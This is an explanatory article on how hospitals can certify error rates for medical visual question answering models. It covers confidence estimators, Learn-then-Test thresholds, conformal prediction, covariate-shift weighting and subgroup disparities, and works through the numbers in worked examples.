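### Nine confidence estimators on medical images

Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi (2026), in *Adapt or Calibrate?*, measured how much coverage one can certify with a given number of labels. They tested five general-purpose models with downloadable weights on three collections of questions about medical images. SLAKE has 2,094 questions about X-ray, CT and MRI scans, GMAI-MMBench has 21,748 multiple-choice questions from many specialties, and PATH-VQA has 6,111 questions about pathology images. On average, the models answered 61% of the questions correctly in SLAKE, 47% in GMAI-MMBench and 40% in PATH-VQA. The researchers used half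 of each collection as a stand-in for a hospital's local labels and the other half as the test.

The researchers compared nine confidence estimators. Two use the model's word probabilities, and three question the model again, for instance by asking for a percentage. The other four are probes, small networks that use the model's internal values to predict whether its answer is right. The researchers trained the probes on 20,000 questions about everyday photographs, so none of the estimators had used medical labels.

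They then used Learn-then-Test with an error limit of 20% and 95% certainty. These are the results for six of the nine estimators on SLAKE, with one threshold for all five models:

| Estimator | AUC | ECE | Certified coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean token entropy (word probabilities) | 0.658 | not a probability | 11.5% |
| P(True) | 0.646 | 0.24 | 9.9% |
| InternalInspector (probe) | 0.681 | 0.03 | 7.6% |
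| BICR (probe) | 0.695 | 0.20 | 6.0% |
| SAPLMA (probe) | 0.628 | 0.13 | 0% |
| Stated confidence | 0.632 | 0.30 | 0% |

No estimator certified more than 11.5% of the answers on SLAKE or 7.1% on GMAI-MMBench, and none certified anything on PATH-VQA.

InternalInspector had by far the lowest ECE but certified less than mean token entropy, whose values are not probabilities. ECE averages over all answers, while certification depends on how many errors remain among the most confident ones.

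A hospital without any labels could accept every answer with a confidence of at least 80%. The researchers tested this rule on two probes, and 28 combinations of probe, model and collection had at least one accepted answer. The error rate among accepted answers was above 20% in 12 of those combinations and reached 72% in the worst one.

### Lower calibration error, same ranking

*Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (Byun, Corbeil and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models from three families on radiology questions. All eight were overconfident, by 19 to 34 percentage points, and larger models were not consistently better calibrated. Platt scaling, a form of logistic recalibration, reduced the expected calibration error of stated confidence on open-ended questions from 0.42 to 0.04, averaged over the mid-sized models.

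But the answers stayed in the same order, so the AUC did not change. For InternVL3-8B on open-ended questions, it was 0.614 before and after. A hospital that accepts the most confident fifth of answers would accept the same ones as before, with the same errors.

Improving the order takes new information. Byun and colleagues asked each question ten times with the original image and ten times with a slightly altered copy, and calculated a score for how likely the answer was to be a hallucination, one that the image does not support. They then fitted three numbers, a, b and d, to labelled answers:

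log-odds of being right = a × confidence + b × hallucination score + d

The AUC for InternVL3-8B's stated confidence rose to 0.742. The average gain was 5.3 points across all eight models, both kinds of question and both ways of measuring confidence, though the score helped little on closed questions, such as those with a yes-or-no answer.

About 100 to 200 labels were enough for this fit. Certification usually takes many more, because estimating three numbers reasonably well is easier than proving that an error rate is below a limit.

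### Retraining the estimator or setting the threshold

A hospital that has paid for labels can spend all of them on certifying a threshold for an existing estimator. Or it can spend half on retraining the estimator with its own cases and certify a threshold with the rest. Khanmohammadi and colleagues compared the two for the probes BICR and InternalInspector, again with one threshold for all five models and a limit of 20%:

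| Questions | Labels | Probe | Threshold only | Half for retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLAKE | 1,000 | BICR | 6.8% | 37.6% |
| SLAKE | 1,000 | InternalInspector | 7.7% | 18.4% |
| GMAI-MMBench | 2,500 | BICR | 0.4% | 9.3% |
| GMAI-MMBench | 2,500 | InternalInspector | 0% | 4.9% |
| PATH-VQA | 2,500 | BICR | 0% | 11.4% |
| PATH-VQA | 2,500 | InternalInspector | 0% | 9.9% |

With 250 labels or fewer, neither method certified anything for the five models together. Using half of the SLAKE labels for Platt scaling of each model, instead of retraining, raised BICR's coverage only to 15.0%. The gain came from making the five models' scores comparable, so a hospital with a single model would not get it.

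Most hospitals would use one model, and the results for single models differ a great deal. This table shows BICR's certified coverage on SLAKE, averaged over five random selections of labels:

| Model | Accuracy | 500 labels: threshold only | 500 labels: half for retraining | 1,000 labels: threshold only | 1,000 labels: half for retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-14B | 72% | 5.7% | 43.0% | 30.5% | 70.0% |
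| Qwen3-VL-8B | 68% | 48.7% | 5.1% | 54.1% | 64.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 65% | 15.0% | 18.9% | 38.2% | 52.3% |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 52% | 0% | 4.2% | 4.4% | 12.4% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B | 48% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

For Qwen3-VL-8B, the original probe already ranked the answers well. Retraining with 500 labels left only 250 to certify the threshold, and coverage fell sharply. For Gemma-3-27B with the InternalInspector probe, coverage was still higher without retraining at 1,000 labels (49.6%, against 35.8% with retraining).

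Khanmohammadi and colleagues suggest that a hospital compare both methods, since both use the same labels. If the hospital then adopts whichever did better, it should run each at 97.5% certainty instead of 95%. At 95%, each method can have a 5% chance of passing by luck, so choosing between two can raise the risk of a mistake to 10%.

Choosing a threshold without correcting for luck is risky. When the researchers chose the lowest threshold that kept errors within 20% on the labelled questions, with no safety margin, the error rate on the test questions exceeded 20% in 409 of 778 cases. With certified thresholds for single models, it exceeded 20% in 1 of 210 cases, where it was 20.3%.

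### Stricter limits

An error limit of 20% is very loose for medicine. If InternVL3.5-14B answered 700 of 1,000 questions without review, the limit would allow up to 140 of those answers to be wrong. The researchers chose the 20% limit as an illustration, not as a clinical standard.

At a limit of 10%, neither method certified anything for the five models together, except in one of five random selections under a different split that used a quarter of the labels for retraining. Some individual models did better on SLAKE. InternVL3.5-14B reached 26.9% on average after retraining, although some selections certified nothing, and Qwen3-VL-8B reached 21.6% with the threshold alone. At a limit of 5%, nothing passed for any model, estimator or number of labels.

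The shortage of labels is part of the reason. The study's test for single models corrects for trying 100 thresholds and uses a cautious formula. Even with no wrong answers among those it accepts, a threshold needs 39 accepted answers to pass at an error limit of 20%, 82 at 10% and 168 at 5%. If retraining leaves 500 labels, a threshold for the 5% limit has to accept at least a third of the answers, and if it accepts only that many, all of them must be correct. But on GMAI-MMBench the researchers also tried to certify thresholds with all 10,878 labels, and that was not enough either, because the models were wrong too often even in their most confident answers. More labels for setting the threshold can't change that.

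### Which cases count as separate

The formulas assume independent cases, but five models answered each SLAKE question, and they tend to fail on the same ones. When Khanmohammadi and colleagues treated the answers as independent, BICR's certified coverage without retraining rose from 6.0% to 26.9%, but the resulting threshold accepted answers with a 20.9% error rate on the test questions, above the limit.

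Hospitals could make a similar mistake by counting questions instead of images. SLAKE has only 180 images, with about 12 questions each, and every image in the test half also appears among the labelled questions, so the certified figures apply only to new questions about the same images. When the researchers counted images instead of questions, BICR's coverage with 1,000 labels fell from 37.6% to 30.6% with retraining and from 6.8% to zero without it. A hospital that labels ten questions on each of 100 scans should count 100 cases if it wants a guarantee for new patients.

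Much of the improvement in ranking after retraining may come from learning which kinds of question the models get right. A simple classifier that used only the text of the question ranked SLAKE answers with an AUC of 0.786, compared with 0.695 for the original BICR probe and 0.835 for the retrained one. However, the text classifier certified much less coverage than the retrained probe (13.3%).

The accepted answers also tend to be for questions where a mistake would do less harm. The researchers sorted the question types by potential harm with help from a language model but no clinician. High-harm questions made up 15% of SLAKE, but only 5% of the answers that the original BICR probe would accept at the best possible threshold. This pattern is not universal, since the models were more accurate on high-harm questions than on the others in GMAI-MMBench.

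### Conformal prediction

Instead of abstaining, a model can give a list of possible diagnoses that is long enough to contain the right one most of the time. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered in the 1990s, sets the length of the list. With 99 labelled scans and a target of 90%, it works as follows:

1. Give each labelled scan a score for how badly the model did, such as 1 minus the probability it gave to the right diagnosis.
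2. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest, because 0.9 × (99 + 1) = 90.
3. For a new scan, list every diagnosis whose score would be no higher than that.

Suppose the 90th smallest score is 0.85. The list then includes every diagnosis with a probability of at least 15%. If the model gives a new scan 60% for pneumonia, 25% for a tumour and 10% for tuberculosis, the list contains pneumonia and tumour.

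The proof assumes only that the labelled scans and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 100 scans is equally likely. If there are no ties, the new scan's score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. This holds even if the model's own probabilities are badly calibrated, though the lists will be longer. Learn-then-Test makes the slightly stronger assumption that the labelled cases are independent draws from one population.

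Conformal prediction is a poor way to decide which answers to accept without review. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker, 2025) describes a test with two possible answers and a target of listing the correct one for 90% of patients. The method could meet that target by listing one correct answer for 80% of patients, both answers for 10% and one wrong answer for 10%, so that single answers are right 89% of the time. It could also meet the target by listing both answers for 90% of patients and one wrong answer for 10%, so that single answers are always wrong.

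### When the patients change

Both guarantees depend on new cases coming from the same population as the labelled ones. Suppose that 2% of a model's accepted answers about ordinary patients are wrong, and 30% of those about patients with a rare condition. At the hospital that supplied the labels, 5% of the accepted answers concern the rare condition. At a second hospital, 30% do:

First hospital: 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 30% = 3.4%

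Second hospital: 0.70 × 2% + 0.30 × 30% = 10.4%

The first hospital can correctly certify an error rate below 5%, but the rate at the second hospital is twice that limit. More labels from the first hospital would only make the estimate of its own error rate, 3.4%, more precise. If the second hospital checked 59 of its own accepted answers, it would find about six errors.

Conformal prediction, which gives a list of possible answers for each case, fails in the same way. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) shows that the lists contain the right answer less often than intended when difficult kinds of cases become more common. Mehrtens and colleagues trained networks to find tumours on slides from three of the Camelyon17 hospitals. Conformal prediction met its target on other images from the same hospitals, but missed it at the remaining two. It also missed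 the target when the researchers changed only the share of images with a tumour.

Recalculating the cut-off with 1,000 labelled images from the new hospitals brought the results back to the target. However, the images were small patches from about 20 slides, so 1,000 labels may not be enough for new patients.

### Weighting the old labels

Under a covariate shift, a hospital may be able to reuse labels from elsewhere. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, give each labelled case a weight:

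weight = how common such patients are in the new setting / how common they are among the labelled cases

Suppose 80 of 100 labelled patients are under 65, but 40% of the new hospital's patients are. Each younger patient gets a weight of 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5, and each older one 0.6 / 0.2 = 3. If the original lists contain the right diagnosis for 95% of younger patients and 70% of older ones, they contain it for 90% of all patients in the old setting but 80% in the new one. The weighted method raises the cut-off until the weighted average is back at 90%, for example when the lists contain the right diagnosis for 99% of younger patients and 84% of older ones.

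Weighting makes the labels go less far. A common formula for the effective number of cases is

(sum of weights)² / sum of squared weights

In the example this is 100² / 200 = 50, so the 100 labelled patients are worth only about 50.

The method also has a safeguard. It adds the new patient's weight to the total and assigns it an infinitely bad score. If that weight is more than 10% of the new total, the cut-off becomes infinite and the list includes every possible diagnosis. In the example, this would happen to a patient with a weight of 12, since 12 / 112 is 10.7%. The list is useless, but the doctor can see from it that the labelled cases include almost nobody like this patient.

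Hospitals seldom know the weights but can estimate them without labels from the new setting. An analyst trains a classifier to tell the two groups of patients apart, then weights each patient by the odds p / (1 − p), where p is the predicted probability that the patient belongs to the new group. A patient with a p of 75% gets a weight of 3.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested weighted conformal prediction on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, using five input variables and aiming for intervals that included the true value 90% of the time. Across 5,000 random splits of the data, ordinary conformal prediction intervals included the true value 90.2% of the time without a shift and 82.2% with one. Weighting raised the 82.2% to 90.8% with the true weights and 91.0% with estimated ones.

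### When the weights cannot be estimated

A classifier that sees the thousands of pixels in a scan, rather than five variables, may recognise the hospital almost perfectly, as classifiers of pathology images often can. A probability of 99% gives a weight of 99, and 99.9% gives 999, so a few unusual cases can decide the cut-off. Even with five variables, one classifier in the aircraft experiment sometimes returned a probability of exactly 1. That would mean an infinite weight, so the researchers had to cap its probabilities at 99%.

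Sometimes the analyst can avoid this problem. If two hospitals differ only in their share of women, and women are otherwise alike in both places, the analyst needs only that share to calculate the weights.

In *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts*, Wang and Goel (2026) cap the weights while estimating them. This makes the cut-off more stable but ignores part of the new population. The average weight should be 1, so if it is 0.97 after capping, 3% of that population is missing. Aiming for 93% instead of 90% makes up for this. If more than 10% is missing, no target can guarantee 90%.

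Without a cap on the weights, extra data may help less than expected. Halving a sampling error normally takes four times as many cases. *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) proves that the error shrinks more slowly when very large weights are common enough. In one setting the theorem covers, halving the error takes about eight times as many cases.

Weighting cannot help if the labelled cases include nobody from a certain group, such as women in the heart-failure data mentioned earlier. It also fails under a relationship shift. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) notes that the weighted method requires the relation between inputs and outcome to stay the same. Reweighting EuroSCORE's original patients, for example, would have reproduced the outdated risks. The hospital cannot detect such a change from data without outcomes, so it has to collect new labels.

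### Why an average guarantee can fail a subgroup

Even without any shift, these guarantees are averages over all patients. Mehrtens and colleagues give the example of a skin classifier used on a population that is 95% white and 5% Black. Lists that contain the right diagnosis for 92% of white patients and 62% of Black patients still meet a 90% target on average:

0.95 × 92% + 0.05 × 62% = 90.5%

In an experiment with seven skin conditions, the lists of possible diagnoses included the right one as often as the overall target required. But they included it more often than the target for ordinary moles and less often for melanoma, the most dangerous condition to miss.

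*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) explains that an exact guarantee for every individual is impossible without assumptions about the data. For a numerical prediction, a method with such a guarantee would have to give ranges of infinite average length.

Letting a model decline to answer when its confidence is low can widen the accuracy gap between groups, as *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) shows. Suppose a model is right for 90% of 900 patients in one group and 60% of 100 patients in another, or 87% overall, and its confidence helps distinguish right answers from wrong ones only in the larger group. When it answers only above a confidence threshold, it answers 600 cases in the larger group and gets 98% right. It answers 50 in the smaller group and still gets 60% right. Overall accuracy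 on the answered cases rises to 95%, but the gap between the groups grows from 30 points to 38.

The direct solution is to certify each group separately, which takes many labels when a group is small. Like multicalibration, it needs outcomes from every group. If women account for 6% of the accepted answers, a hospital has to check about 980 randomly chosen answers to get 59 about women, and all 59 have to be right to certify an error rate below 5%. The hospital could instead label a larger share of women's cases, if it has enough of them. Mehrtens and colleagues add that a hospital with that many labels might do better to use them to improve the classifier.
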